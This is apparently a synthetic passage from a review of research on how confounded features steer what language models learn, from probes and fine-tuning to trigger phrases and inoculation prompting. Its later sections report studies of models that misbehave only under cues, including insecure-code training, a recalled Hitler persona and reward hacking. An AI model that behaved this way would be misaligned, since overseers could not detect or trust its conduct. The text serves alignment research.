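The in-context test in the feature-strength study adds little to this. It used only the first 21 features, and its order had a correlation of 0.63 with the fine-tuning order. The probe reached 0.87 on the same features, although the study's author describes the two levels of agreement as roughly the same. If we treat the in-context test's 32 pairs as the data points, a 95 per cent interval for the 0.63 correlation runs from about 0.36 to 0.80.

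Margins in context are about a sixth as large as after fine-tuning, so a feature that wins by 6 nats (99.8 per cent probability) after fine-tuning would win by 1 nat (73 per cent) in context. The small model's weak ability to classify from examples could explain this gap even if its preferences are the same in both settings.

Even large models don't always infer the intended rule from ambiguous examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares ambiguous examples with ones that identify the intended rule, using Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher with the identifying examples, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. Accuracy alone doesn't show which other rule the models followed, if any.

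### What changes with instruction tuning

Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 suggest that instruction tuning leaves many preferences from pretraining in place but makes models respond more to what a user wants or suggests.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests whether models' cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people) come mainly from pretraining or finetuning. It finetunes different pretrained models on the same instruction data, and the same pretrained model on different instruction data. The finetuned models' patterns of bias group mainly by pretrained model, and the choice of instruction data makes little difference.

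This is good evidence that differences between models come from pretraining, but it doesn't show that instruction tuning has little effect. If every instruction dataset made models more responsive to a confident tone, for example, all the tuned models would change in the same direction and still group by pretrained model. Detecting such a shared change requires comparing the tuned models with their pretrained versions.

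*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares pretrained and tuned models by adding a cue to a question, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is right, and checking whether the model changes its answer. Across 25 combinations of bias and data set, the pretrained models almost never changed their answers in response to the cue, while the tuned models did so more often.

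The work also looks for traces of this behaviour in the pretrained models' activations, by measuring how well activations separate prompts on which the tuned model gave in from prompts on which it resisted. The pretrained models' activations contained a weak signal, which tuning made three to five times stronger. The tuned models' answers depended causally on this signal. So tuning apparently built on an existing signal, but the preference in behaviour was new.

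This evidence has two limitations. Adding a cue and observing the answer measures how sensitive a model is to that cue, but doesn't show that the cue would outweigh another feature. Instruction tuning may also have influenced some of the pretrained models, since Qwen2.5's developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

Tuning can also make a model choose the same option more consistently without changing which option it chooses most often. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) had models translate ambiguous Chinese sentences 50 times each. The pretrained models' translations varied more, while the tuned models tended to settle on one reading. When a test compares features, such a change would widen the margins between them without changing their ranking, so a comparison of pretrained and tuned models should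 report both the margins and the ranking.

It should also check that the pretrained model can do the task. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) gave Llama, Mistral and Qwen models 32 labelled examples and asked them to detect advertising for illegal goods or services. The tuned versions did better in all three families. According to the paper, this was partly because they kept to the required labels. A pretrained model that often produces something other than a valid label will seem to have weak preferences, regardless of what it has inferred from the examples.

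### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Extractability has the most support. It predicts which feature wins in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and work on images also supports it. In a 2020 experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, which Hermann and colleagues summarise, networks usually came to represent whichever of two equally predictive image features was easier to read with a linear classifier before training. Extractability also explains why both versions of GPT-3 followed sentiment over punctuation. Although sentiment depends on meaning, a review usually expresses it in many places, so a pretrained model can detect it easily.

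Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn the simplest rule that fits the examples. If "simple" refers to the text, this doesn't explain why RoBERTa-base usually followed the form of the main verb instead of checking for the word "the", since few rules are simpler than that check. If "simple" means simple for the pretrained model to compute, simplicity bias is consistent with the result, but it is then much the same idea as extractability.

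Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism. Once a model has learned one feature well enough to predict the labels, its errors become too small to teach it another. Suppose the classifier's log-odds for the correct label are

*z* = *aα* + *bβ*,

where *α* and *β* are the sizes of the two features' signals and *a* and *b* are the weights it learns, both starting at zero. With the standard training loss, ln(1 + *e*^−*z*), each step increases *a* in proportion to *α*(1 − *p*) and *b* in proportion to *β*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct label. The weights therefore stay in the ratio *α* to *β*, and the features' contributions to *z* stay in the ratio *α*² to *β*².

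If *α* is 3 and *β* is 2, the stronger feature contributes 2.8 nats and the weaker one 1.2 when *z* reaches 4. When the two features conflict, the stronger one therefore outweighs the weaker by about 1.5 nats. Since 1 − *p* has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, learning is 28 times slower than at the start, and the weaker feature's contribution is unlikely to reach the stronger one's. The contributions are proportional to *α*² and *β*², which matches the account of probes based on the size of activation shifts.

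Hermann and colleagues found that linear classifiers were relatively free of this bias and that it grew with a network's depth. This is compatible with the calculation, which is for a linear classifier, because the data differ. Each feature in their data predicted the label correctly at most 90 per cent of the time, so the two features sometimes predicted different labels, and a linear classifier could learn the best weights from those cases. In confounded examples the features always predict the same label, so the size of their signals determines which one the classifier favours.

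Gradient starvation can explain why a fine-tuned model neglects the weaker feature, but not why that feature is weaker to begin with. It also can't directly explain the preferences Si and colleagues found, because in-context learning involves no gradient steps.

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Two features that are equally predictive in confounded examples may not have been equally predictive in earlier training. Online reviews often come with ratings, so connecting sentiment with a number at the end helps a model predict such text. Inference tasks in instruction data would likewise have made the relation between two sentences predictive of a label. A preference that seems to reflect availability may therefore reflect predictivity the model learned earlier.

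The simplest explanation from pretraining, that models prefer features they have seen often, fits only some of the evidence. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* gives it some support, reporting that models tend to choose frequent readings of ambiguous Chinese sentences. But it explains the 2026 ranking poorly. Leetspeak is rare in ordinary text but ranks near the top, while false claims are common and lying ranks near the bottom. RoBERTa-base also mostly ignored the word "the", which is about as frequent as any feature could be.

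How much a feature helps to predict the rest of a text may matter more. Detecting that a passage is in Spanish or leetspeak changes a model's predictions for nearly every later token, while detecting that it contains a lie changes far fewer. This would explain why pretraining gives language a large effect on the activations, but not why planted words are strong in fine-tuning, since "walnut" is almost no help in predicting the text that follows.

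One could test the idea by measuring how much each feature reduces a pretrained model's prediction error on the rest of a passage, then comparing these reductions with the ranking. A stronger test would be to pretrain small models on collections of text that differ only in how informative one feature is. For example, lies could occur at random in one collection and always come before a correction in another. If the idea is right, lying should rank higher in the model trained on the second collection.

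## Can instructions or added examples make a model follow the weaker feature?

People who train a model on confounded examples usually know which of the two features they want it to follow. If they want the weaker one, they can describe it in the prompt, make it more prominent in the texts, or add examples in which the two features conflict. How well each method works depends on whether the model learns from its prompt, through fine-tuning, or through a probe.

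### Changing the prompt

Si and colleagues tried four changes to their prompts of 16 confounded examples, one at a time:

- **Meaningful labels:** words replace 1 and 0, such as "movie" and "other" when the intended feature is topic.
- **Instruction:** the prompt begins by naming the intended feature and saying what 1 and 0 stand for.
- **Explanations:** a fixed sentence before each label gives the reason for it, such as that the review ends with an exclamation mark. The model then writes such a sentence for the new text before labelling it.
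- **Conflict cases:** half of the examples become conflict cases, labelled by the intended feature.

They then measured how often the model labelled new conflict cases by the intended feature, which was either the data set's usual task, such as toxicity, or an alternative, such as length.

| Intended feature and model | No change | Labels | Instruction | Explanations | Conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
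| Usual task, davinci | 39.5% | +11.9 | +1.6 | +14.4 | +12.9 |
| Usual task, text-davinci-002 | 59.1% | +7.1 | +12.2 | +6.9 | +9.4 |
| Alternative, davinci | 46.9% | +15.6 | −2.4 | +14.3 | +18.6 |
| Alternative, text-davinci-002 | 30.5% | +24.4 | +24.2 | +33.8 | +21.1 |

Instructions barely affected davinci, the pretrained model, but worked well on the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. The other three changes worked on both.

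These averages over features and data sets combine very different cases. The figures for the usual task leave out sentiment, which both models already strongly preferred. The figures for the alternatives include features that the models already followed more often than the usual one. Before any change, davinci followed genre over entailment in 88.5 per cent of cases, but punctuation over sentiment in only 1.7 per cent. The averages therefore don't show how well each change makes a model follow the weaker feature.

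The sentiment tests with text-davinci-002 are more useful for this, because sentiment won all of them easily at first. The figures are the percentages of conflict cases in which the model followed the rival feature:

| Rival of sentiment | No change | Labels | Instruction | Explanations | Conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Length | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
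| Words in capitals | 1.6 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

Almost every intervention made the model follow topic, but none made it follow punctuation reliably. Even with explanations, it followed punctuation only half the time, so sentiment no longer determined the label, but punctuation didn't either. The model therefore has to recognise the intended feature as well as overcome a strong preference for another. Si and colleagues suspect that features such as word overlap are harder for it to recognise.

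Telling the pretrained model davinci to classify reviews by source reduced how often it did so, from 43.9 to 22.4 per cent of cases. Meaningful labels raised the figure to 99.0 per cent, and conflict cases raised it to 99.7. The label words themselves may explain much of the first increase, because a pretrained model continues text and "movie" is a likely word after a film review.

One weak result for explanations may be due to a mistake. In the toxicity task, text-davinci-002 followed words in capitals 52.0 per cent of the time with explanations and 51.2 per cent without, while explanations raised every other alternative to at least 87.9 per cent. For capitals, the paper's appendix lists the same explanation under both labels, that the comment contains a word in capitals. If the prompts also used the same explanation for both labels, it was useless, which would account for the weak result.

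These models date from 2022 or earlier, and they differ in pretraining as well as instruction tuning. Current instruction-tuned models probably follow such instructions more reliably. We know less about whether the davinci result holds for newer pretrained models, because few people have run this kind of test on them.

### Naming the feature during training

The August 2026 feature-strength study used a similar instruction in fine-tuning. When the named feature is the use of exact figures, for example, the prompt tells the model to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else, and it states which answer means many figures and which means none. The study named each feature in turn in all 663 pairs, giving 1,326 conditions, and compared these prompts with a neutral prompt of the same structure.

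Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned model towards it in the large majority of conditions, including most of those where that feature had been losing. The author doesn't give exact shares or report how often the named feature then won. The missing win rate matters because a shift from −12 to −6 nats counts as movement towards the named feature, yet the model would still follow the other feature with a probability above 99 per cent. Naming some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, moved the model away from them, perhaps because they had little left to gain.

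In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, naming worked well for all the safety-relevant features, even lying. No other method in the study did as well for lying.

The instruction may work by telling the model how to answer, without changing what it learns from the examples. An instruction-tuned model could follow such a prompt with no training. Training with the instruction and testing without it would separate the two effects, but the study reports no such test. The difference matters if the trained behaviour has to carry over to other prompts, but hardly matters for a classifier that always receives the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) removes the instruction after training, but its instruction names the unwanted behaviour instead of the intended one.

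Naming a feature in the instruction had almost no effect on probes. The instruction came before the passage, so the model could use it when processing every later token, but the activations for the passage hardly changed. An averaged probe follows whichever feature shifts those activations further, so it mostly kept following the same one. A probe at the answer position might respond more, since that is where the model prepares its answer, but the study doesn't report this test either.

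### Making the weaker feature more intense

Another way to try to make a model follow the weaker feature is to exaggerate that feature. This was tested for the 33 features that can vary in intensity. The classifier still sorted one of the resulting passages, the wholly false one about tides, by its flat tone.

On average, exaggeration moved fine-tuned models towards the weaker feature by 3.7 nats and probes by only 0.22. The winner changed in one of the 663 probe contests. This suggests that an outrageous lie shifts the averaged activations only slightly further than a mild one.

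In fine-tuning, the effect was largest where it was needed least:

| Gap between the features | Average movement towards the weaker feature |
|---|---|
| Large | 2.2 nats |
| Medium | 4.4 nats |
| Near-tie | 6.7 nats |

The winning feature changed in 58 per cent of near-ties, but retraining alone can also change the winner in a near-tie. A feature that lost the first run partly by chance will tend to do better in the next run even if no one exaggerates it. Repeating the runs with the original passages would show how much of the 6.7 nats comes from this effect.

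Exaggeration also has a practical drawback, because a detector trained on absurd lies might miss the ordinary ones its developer presumably cares about. The study tests whether exaggeration changes which feature the model follows, but it doesn't test whether the resulting classifier recognises subtle cases.

### Adding examples that break the confound

The most direct remedy is to add counterexamples, which are conflict cases labelled by the intended feature. If a developer wants to detect code but has only examples of Spanish code and English prose, the counterexamples are English code labelled as code and Spanish prose labelled as prose.

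The feature-strength study found that, for both fine-tuning and probes, the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training data. Fifty counterexamples should then help about as much among 10,000 confounded examples as among 1,000. The text doesn't give the number needed for a typical pair of features. Warstadt and colleagues' RoBERTa experiments can't test the claim because they replaced a share of the training data, which changes the number and share of counterexamples together.

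The earlier gradient starvation calculation suggests why the number might matter more. The trained classifier favours the correct label by 4 nats on confounded examples, so its error, 1 − *p*, is 0.018. On a counterexample, it favours the wrong label by about 1.5 nats, so the error is 0.82. Each counterexample therefore changes the weights about 45 times as much as a confounded example of the same size. Adding more confounded examples has little effect because the classifier already gets them right.

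In another experiment, only one kind of conflict case was available. The model trained on three of the four combinations of two features, with the third labelled by the weaker feature, and was tested on the fourth. Adding the third combination moved nearly every pair towards the weaker feature, by 10 to 20 nats. The model labelled the fourth combination correctly in 69 per cent of pairs, but consistently failed when the original gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats. Most failures involved safety-relevant behaviours such as lying. When the stronger feature was a change to the whole text, such as leetspeak, the added examples had almost no effect.

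Part of the difficulty is that three combinations still leave the rule open. Suppose the developer adds English code but has no Spanish prose:

| Passage | Label in training | "It is code" | "It is code or in Spanish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | X | X | X |
| English prose | Y | Y | Y |
| English code | X | X | X |
| Spanish prose | None | Y | X |

Both rules fit everything the model has seen. A model that already relies heavily on language can fit the new examples by learning that English code is also X, while still treating Spanish as a sign of X. Only examples of Spanish prose labelled Y rule this out. Ten examples of each kind may therefore work better than 20 of one kind, though the study doesn't report this comparison.

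### Training a model to switch features on request

A developer can train a model to follow instructions about which feature to use, instead of training it to always use the same one. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, call this Focus Instruction Tuning. Every training prompt contains a task, and 95 per cent also contain an instruction to focus on one feature, ignore one, or focus on one and ignore another. The target answer is the correct one unless the instruction says to focus on the unwanted feature, in which case it is the answer that feature suggests.

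In an example from Lamb and colleagues, an old man helps a younger man remember the details of a party, and the question is who has trouble remembering things. If the instruction is to ignore age, the target answer is the younger man, as the story implies, but if the instruction is to focus on age, it is the old man, as the stereotype suggests.

They applied the method to Llama, Mistral and Vicuna models that already had instruction tuning. One task was natural language inference on texts of different genres, with each genre linked to one answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target, averaged over test sets in which this link was strong, weak or reversed:

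| Model | Told to use genre: focus tuning | Told to use genre: ordinary fine-tuning | Told to ignore genre: focus tuning | Told to ignore genre: ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 96.3 | 33.4 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Llama | 92.9 | 35.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Vicuna | 89.4 | 33.7 | 78.1 | 89.1 |

Focus tuning clearly taught the models to switch, but it didn't make them better at the intended task, and Vicuna did noticeably worse than after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning did well because Lamb and colleagues made genre independent of the correct answer in the training data, so the models gained nothing by relying on it.

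The method can't resolve a complete confound in its own training data. If *y* and *y*ₛ are the same in every example, the target is the same whatever the instruction is, so training doesn't teach the model to use the instruction. Likewise, in ordinary fine-tuning on confounded examples, an instruction that names a feature can help a model that already follows instructions, but the examples don't teach the model to follow it.

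Focus tuning might still help if a model first learned, on other data, to follow instructions about which feature to use. Results on a set of questions about social stereotypes give this some support. The models trained on six kinds of stereotype and were then tested on three new ones. When told to ignore a new stereotype, they answered correctly about 97 to 98 per cent of the time, though ordinary fine-tuning reached 98 to 99 per cent. When told to rely on a new one, they did so 83 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the new stereotypes resembled the old ones. It is still unknown whether a model that learned to ignore age and gender could then ignore leetspeak in a confounded data set.

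### What to do when the confound stays in the data

A developer who can't remove a confound should first collect a few conflict cases of both kinds and keep some for testing. If a sycophancy detector's examples all pair sycophancy with users who seek validation, the conflict cases are candid replies to such users and sycophantic replies to other people.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a simple check that uses such cases, where a text contains a suspect cue but its correct label differs from the one the cue suggests. The check compares how often the classifier gives the suggested label to these texts with how often it does so when the cue is absent. Suppose the detector flags 30 of 100 candid replies to people seeking validation, but only 10 of 100 candid replies to others. The difference is about 3.5 standard errors, which is good evidence that the detector relies on validation-seeking. *UNMASK*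 looks for texts with misleading cues in the training data, but fully confounded data contain none, so the developer has to find them elsewhere or write them.

The remaining conflict cases should go into training. When fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model, it also makes sense to name the intended feature in the prompt and to keep that instruction in the prompt when the model is used. For a pretrained model that learns from its prompt, the evidence favours meaningful labels, explanations or conflict cases over an instruction. Nobody seems to have tested whether naming a feature helps when fine-tuning a pretrained model, since the Qwen models in the 2026 study were probably post-trained.

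The study suggests that fine-tuning may be easier to steer than a probe when some confounding is unavoidable, because naming and intensity affect fine-tuning much more. This is reasonable advice for someone with no counterexamples, but counterexamples affect both methods, so someone with plenty of them may not need to give up the probe, which takes less compute.

The advice is less certain for lying and similar features. Adding one combination often failed, and the evidence that naming works well comes from a single 27-billion-parameter model, tested on passages written by another model. The study doesn't report whether naming and counterexamples work better together, or whether either helps when five or six features vary at once.

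It may also be unclear which feature is unwanted. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that outperforms earlier ones on real fine-tuning tasks. But if two features always occur together, the labels alone can't show which one the developer meant, so some information has to come from outside the examples.

Written counterexamples can introduce another confound. If every confounded example comes from real conversations and every counterexample from a language model, the classifier could learn to follow validation-seeking in real conversations and sycophancy in artificial ones. It would then pass a test on artificial conflict cases and still fail in use. Generating all four combinations in the same way would make the source less informative. The final test should still use real conflict cases, even if the developer can find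 only a few dozen.

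## When do tags, system prompts and trigger phrases come to control a model's behaviour?

When every training prompt contains the same feature, anything the model learns from those prompts may depend on that feature. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to give shorter answers, and every training conversation opens with the same system prompt (general instructions placed before the user's first message). The model could learn to always give short answers, or to give them only after that system prompt. To find out which, the developer has to test the model without the system prompt.

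A prompt feature that stays the same throughout training can also lose influence it had before. Suppose a tag in the prompt selects the language of the answer, and it selects English in every training example. The model could keep following the tag, or it could start writing in English regardless of the tag. Experiments from 2026 produced both results, and small differences in the prompts often determined which one occurred.

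### How a model comes to ignore a tag

One group of researchers trained models on prompts for which two behaviours look the same, then tested them on prompts for which the behaviours differ. Most of their experiments used Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, presumably the instruction-tuned version, since it followed the prompts reliably before this training.

In the language experiments, the prompt told the model to respond according to the metadata and then gave a tag, such as [lang: English], and an ordinary question. The model obeyed the tag at first. After training, the results depended on which languages the tag had named:

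| Tag in training | Tag in the test | Language of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | English |
| Spanish | English | English |
| English, French or German | Spanish | Spanish |
| English, British English or Scottish English | Spanish | A form of English |

The model stopped following the tag when it had seen only English or three varieties of English, but kept following it when it had seen only Spanish or three different languages.

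The loss of obedience is surprising because the model already answered in English at least 95 per cent of the time under the English tag, so training had almost nothing to change. The answers it trained on came from another model that also obeyed Spanish tags, so the trained model behaved unlike both that model and its own earlier version.

Explicit switches had a similar effect. The prompt might tell the model to mention elephants if a flag is 0 and cats otherwise, and then set the flag to 0. After training with the flag always at 0, the model almost always ignored a flag set to 1. When the researchers left out the rule and asked directly for one behaviour in training and the other in the test, the model was much more likely to do as asked.

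They compared four training methods: fine-tuning on another model's answers, fine-tuning on the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning with two different rewards. Fine-tuning on another model's answers was the most likely to cause "transfer", their term for the trained behaviour spreading to the test prompts.

The researchers timed transfer by the point when the original behaviour had fallen to 50 per cent on the test prompts. The model also had to keep more than 90 per cent of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A reader then suggested that training on another model's answers might weaken instruction-following in general, and that the ignored tags were just one symptom. In response, the researchers also required the model to keep 90 per cent of its original performance on olympiad problems and on FollowBench, a test of instruction-following.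 Under the stricter rule, training on the model's own answers looked more effective, because it did less damage to other abilities. The other main conclusions stayed the same. A general decline of less than 10 per cent can't easily explain why one tag lost most of its effect.

Individual outcomes are still hard to predict. A model trained on requests to mention elephants would still mention cats on request, but one trained on requests to mention plants wouldn't switch to animals. With a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, the original behaviour sometimes remained even when the researchers added far more steps than needed to compensate. They doubt that any short theory covers all their results.

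### Why English and Spanish might differ

A small calculation shows how the choice of language could matter. Let the log-odds of answering in the training language be

*z* = *αh* + *tg*,

where *h* is the weight on a habit of always using that language, *α* is the size of the signal behind the habit, and *g* is the weight on the tag. The value of *t* is +1 if the tag names the training language and −1 if it names the other one. Before training, *h* is 0 and *g* is 4, so the model obeys either tag with a probability of 98 per cent.

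In training, *t* is always +1, so any weights with *αh* + *g* = 4 do equally well. If training also penalises large weights, it favours the combination with the smallest *h*² + *g*². The habit then contributes 4*α*²/(*α*² + 1) nats and the tag 4/(*α*² + 1).

Suppose always writing English is an easy habit, with *α* = 2. The habit contributes 3.2 nats and the tag 0.8. Under a Spanish tag, the log-odds of English are 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4, so the model writes English 92 per cent of the time. If always writing Spanish is a harder habit, with *α* = ½, the habit contributes 0.8 nats and the tag 3.2, so the model writes English under an English tag 92 per cent of the time. With English, French and German in training, no single habit fits all the examples, so the tag must keep its weight.

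The researchers gave a similar explanation based on a penalty on weights, and noted that Qwen had probably seen much more English than Spanish. They weren't satisfied with this explanation, because a penalty on weights should also wear away other abilities the training doesn't use, and most of those survived.

### When a cue brings back misbehaviour

Training can also have the opposite effect, giving a feature control it lacked before. This result appears mainly in research on emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

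Inoculation prompting, a method from Wichers and colleagues, is meant to teach a model to misbehave only when asked. Training prompts include a request for the unwanted behaviour, such as an instruction to hard-code the solution to a programming test, and prompts used after training leave the request out.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined this remedy and two others, which are mixing the bad examples with benign ones and training on benign examples afterwards. They put eight open questions to the trained models, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue that resembled the bad examples:

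| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% benign chat | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Same | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | Same | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | The answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

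Mixing in benign examples left misbehaviour under the coding cue that a developer who asked only the plain questions would have missed. Later benign training removed nearly all of this misbehaviour as well.

It is unclear which part of the coding cue mattered. Insecure code and benign chat differ in topic, format and source, and the cue reproduced several of the code's features at once. Dubiński and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment in which all the training data were recipes and only the fish dishes contained something poisonous, so fish was the main difference between good and bad examples. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7 per cent of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip. This shows that a topic can become a condition for misaligned behaviour, but the experiment did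 not test which feature becomes the condition when several distinguish the bad examples.

The largest effects came from inoculation. In one experiment, the training examples led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a prompt asked for a particular answer format. The researchers inoculated against this with a system prompt about adopting unexpected characters in roleplay, which worked in nine of ten runs. Without a system prompt, the models from those nine runs almost never called themselves Hitler, while models that had no inoculation did so 31 per cent of the time. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler close to 100 per cent of the time.

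Other prompts could also bring the persona back, but how often they did so varied. After a system prompt that asked the model to be funny when roleplaying, some of the trained models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so 90 per cent of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, only very close variants of it brought the persona back. The range of prompts that trigger the persona evidently depends on the wording of the inoculation prompt and on chance.

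These models learned from fixed sets of examples, mostly written by people or other models. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers, so Dubiński and colleagues also tried training models on their own false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved substantially in a similar comparison, but Qwen3-32B didn't.

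### Does the content of an inoculation prompt matter?

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if a fixed prompt can become a condition for whatever the model learns alongside it, some of the benefit of inoculation may be unrelated to what the prompt requests. It calls a trait "conditionalized" to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the trait is much stronger with that pattern than with a range of prompts that lack it.

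One way to check is to replace the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about honey or Venus, and then test the model without it. Irrelevant sentences weakened some of the learned traits in five of seven setups. In a sixth, which taught the model to write in Spanish and capitals, they slightly helped the traits to generalise. The seventh was inconclusive.

A fixed inoculation prompt can also suppress traits the developer wants to keep. In one setup, a model learned to give playful answers in French while instructed only to be playful. When tested without the instruction, it had lost most of its French along with its playfulness. Training with thousands of rewordings of the instruction brought back most of the French and only a little of the playfulness. But in most of the other setups, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait.

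Emergent misalignment tended to be strongest when training and testing used the same system prompt, even an unremarkable one. Replacing Qwen's default prompt with another neutral one reduced the misalignment. A study that changes the prompt between training and testing could therefore underestimate the effect of the training. Varying the text of the system prompt doesn't fully solve this, because the markers that enclose it stay the same and the model's behaviour can depend on them too.

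If the added prompt already makes the model produce exactly what the training examples contain, the model has little left to learn. Low misbehaviour in the test then shows that training had little effect, not that the model learned one trait without another.

The experiments used fairly weak instruction-tuned models with one run per condition, so they can't show how much of inoculation's success comes from the prompt being constant. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* acknowledges that the content usually matters too. The researchers who studied language tags found evidence for this when they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored. An inoculation prompt substantially reduced later hacking, but a string of gibberish in its place didn't.

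These findings may be compatible. In the forum post's reward-hacking setup, irrelevant sentences seemed to weaken the broader misalignment more than they weakened the hacking itself. Perhaps side effects become tied to a context more easily than the behaviour shown in the training examples does.

The same researchers also wrote the inoculation prompt as a flag, with 0 for hacking and 1 for doing what the user wants. A model trained with the flag at 0 and tested with it at 1 hacked at least as much as a model trained without inoculation. Inoculation worked again when they reworded the test prompt, which made it differ from the training prompt by more than the flag's value. A developer who wants a behaviour to stay in its training context should probably make that context look quite different from ordinary use.

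### A condition created by accident

Chat software often inserts a system prompt without the user noticing. In 2026, an experimenter who had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 benign conversations to produce a well-behaved model for comparison discovered that Qwen's software had added its default system prompt to every conversation: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant."

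The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0 per cent of the time with this prompt and 2.1 per cent of the time with only its second sentence. The rates were 5.2 and 1.1 per cent in a second run, and 5.4 and 1.7 per cent in a third. The original model gave no misaligned answers with either version, so the first sentence's effect came from the fine-tuning.

The effect is small and depends heavily on which questions are asked. These percentages leave out incoherent answers, which were more common with the full prompt. If we count every answer, the gap in the main run shrinks to about 1.6 percentage points (3.5 against 1.9 per cent). Nearly all of this gap came from 18 questions that the experimenter wrote, mostly about practical decisions. On the eight standard questions, which Dubiński and colleagues also used, the average gap was 0.04 percentage points. Three questions accounted for almost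 half the total effect.

It is also unclear why benign conversations caused any misalignment. One possible cause is that some of the earlier replies in them came from an older data set with a few harmful answers. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's safety training. The full default prompt made the effect stronger.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the sentence's meaning from the effect of its appearing in every conversation. Qwen's developers had probably used the same sentence in the original instruction tuning, so fine-tuning may have linked new behaviour to "You are Qwen" more easily than it would have to an arbitrary sentence. Repeating the fine-tuning with an arbitrary sentence in every conversation would show whether familiarity mattered.

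### Choosing between behaviours the model already has

In the flag experiments, training on one value made the model ignore the flag. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced the reverse, where training on one label made the model rely on it completely. They treat a model as a mixture of policies, each of which specifies how to answer every kind of prompt:

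π(*y*|*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ πᵢ(*y*|*x*).

Here, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *w*ᵢ is the share of answers that come from policy *i*. Suppose reinforcement learning can change only these shares, and each share is proportional to *e*^*η*ᵢ. If *r*ᵢ is a policy's average reward on the training prompts and *r̄* is the average over the whole mixture, then *η*ᵢ changes at the rate

*w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*).

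Policies that earn more than the average take over. Their behaviour on any other kind of prompt doesn't enter the formula.

Barzdukas and colleagues created such a mixture by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The questions are the same under both labels, and the model starts by choosing each character about half the time.

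The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and the model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent under label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero under label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The questions were identical under both labels, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them.

This probably differs from the flag experiments because of what the models could do at the start. Alice and Bob both depend on the label, so training had no label-free policy to select. If the mixture also contained a general policy that answered every question, that policy would earn as much reward as Alice on label A. Suppose Alice starts with a share of 0.5, the general policy with 0.2 and Bob with 0.3. If answering earns 0.6 and refusing earns nothing, the average reward is 0.42, so *η* rises at 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 for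 Alice and at 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036 for the general policy. Alice's *η* rises faster only because her starting share was larger. If a model already tends to rely on a label, reinforcement learning on confounded prompts can strengthen that tendency.

An experiment with years as labels fits this prediction. One policy answered questions dated up to 2025 and another answered those dated up to 2026, so both earned the same reward on questions from 2025. The first policy made up 15 per cent of the examples used to create the mixture and the second 5 per cent, a ratio of three to one. After reinforcement learning on questions from 2025, the first policy's share was 81 per cent, leaving at most 19 per cent for the second, a ratio of more than four to one. Further training on questions from 2026 moved the model to the second policy, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero because no policy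 in the mixture answered them.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as deliberately artificial. They created the policies themselves and marked the prompts with explicit labels. Their experiments show that training on one label can ruin performance on another, but not how often ordinary training does this.

### Does the condition depend on wording or meaning?

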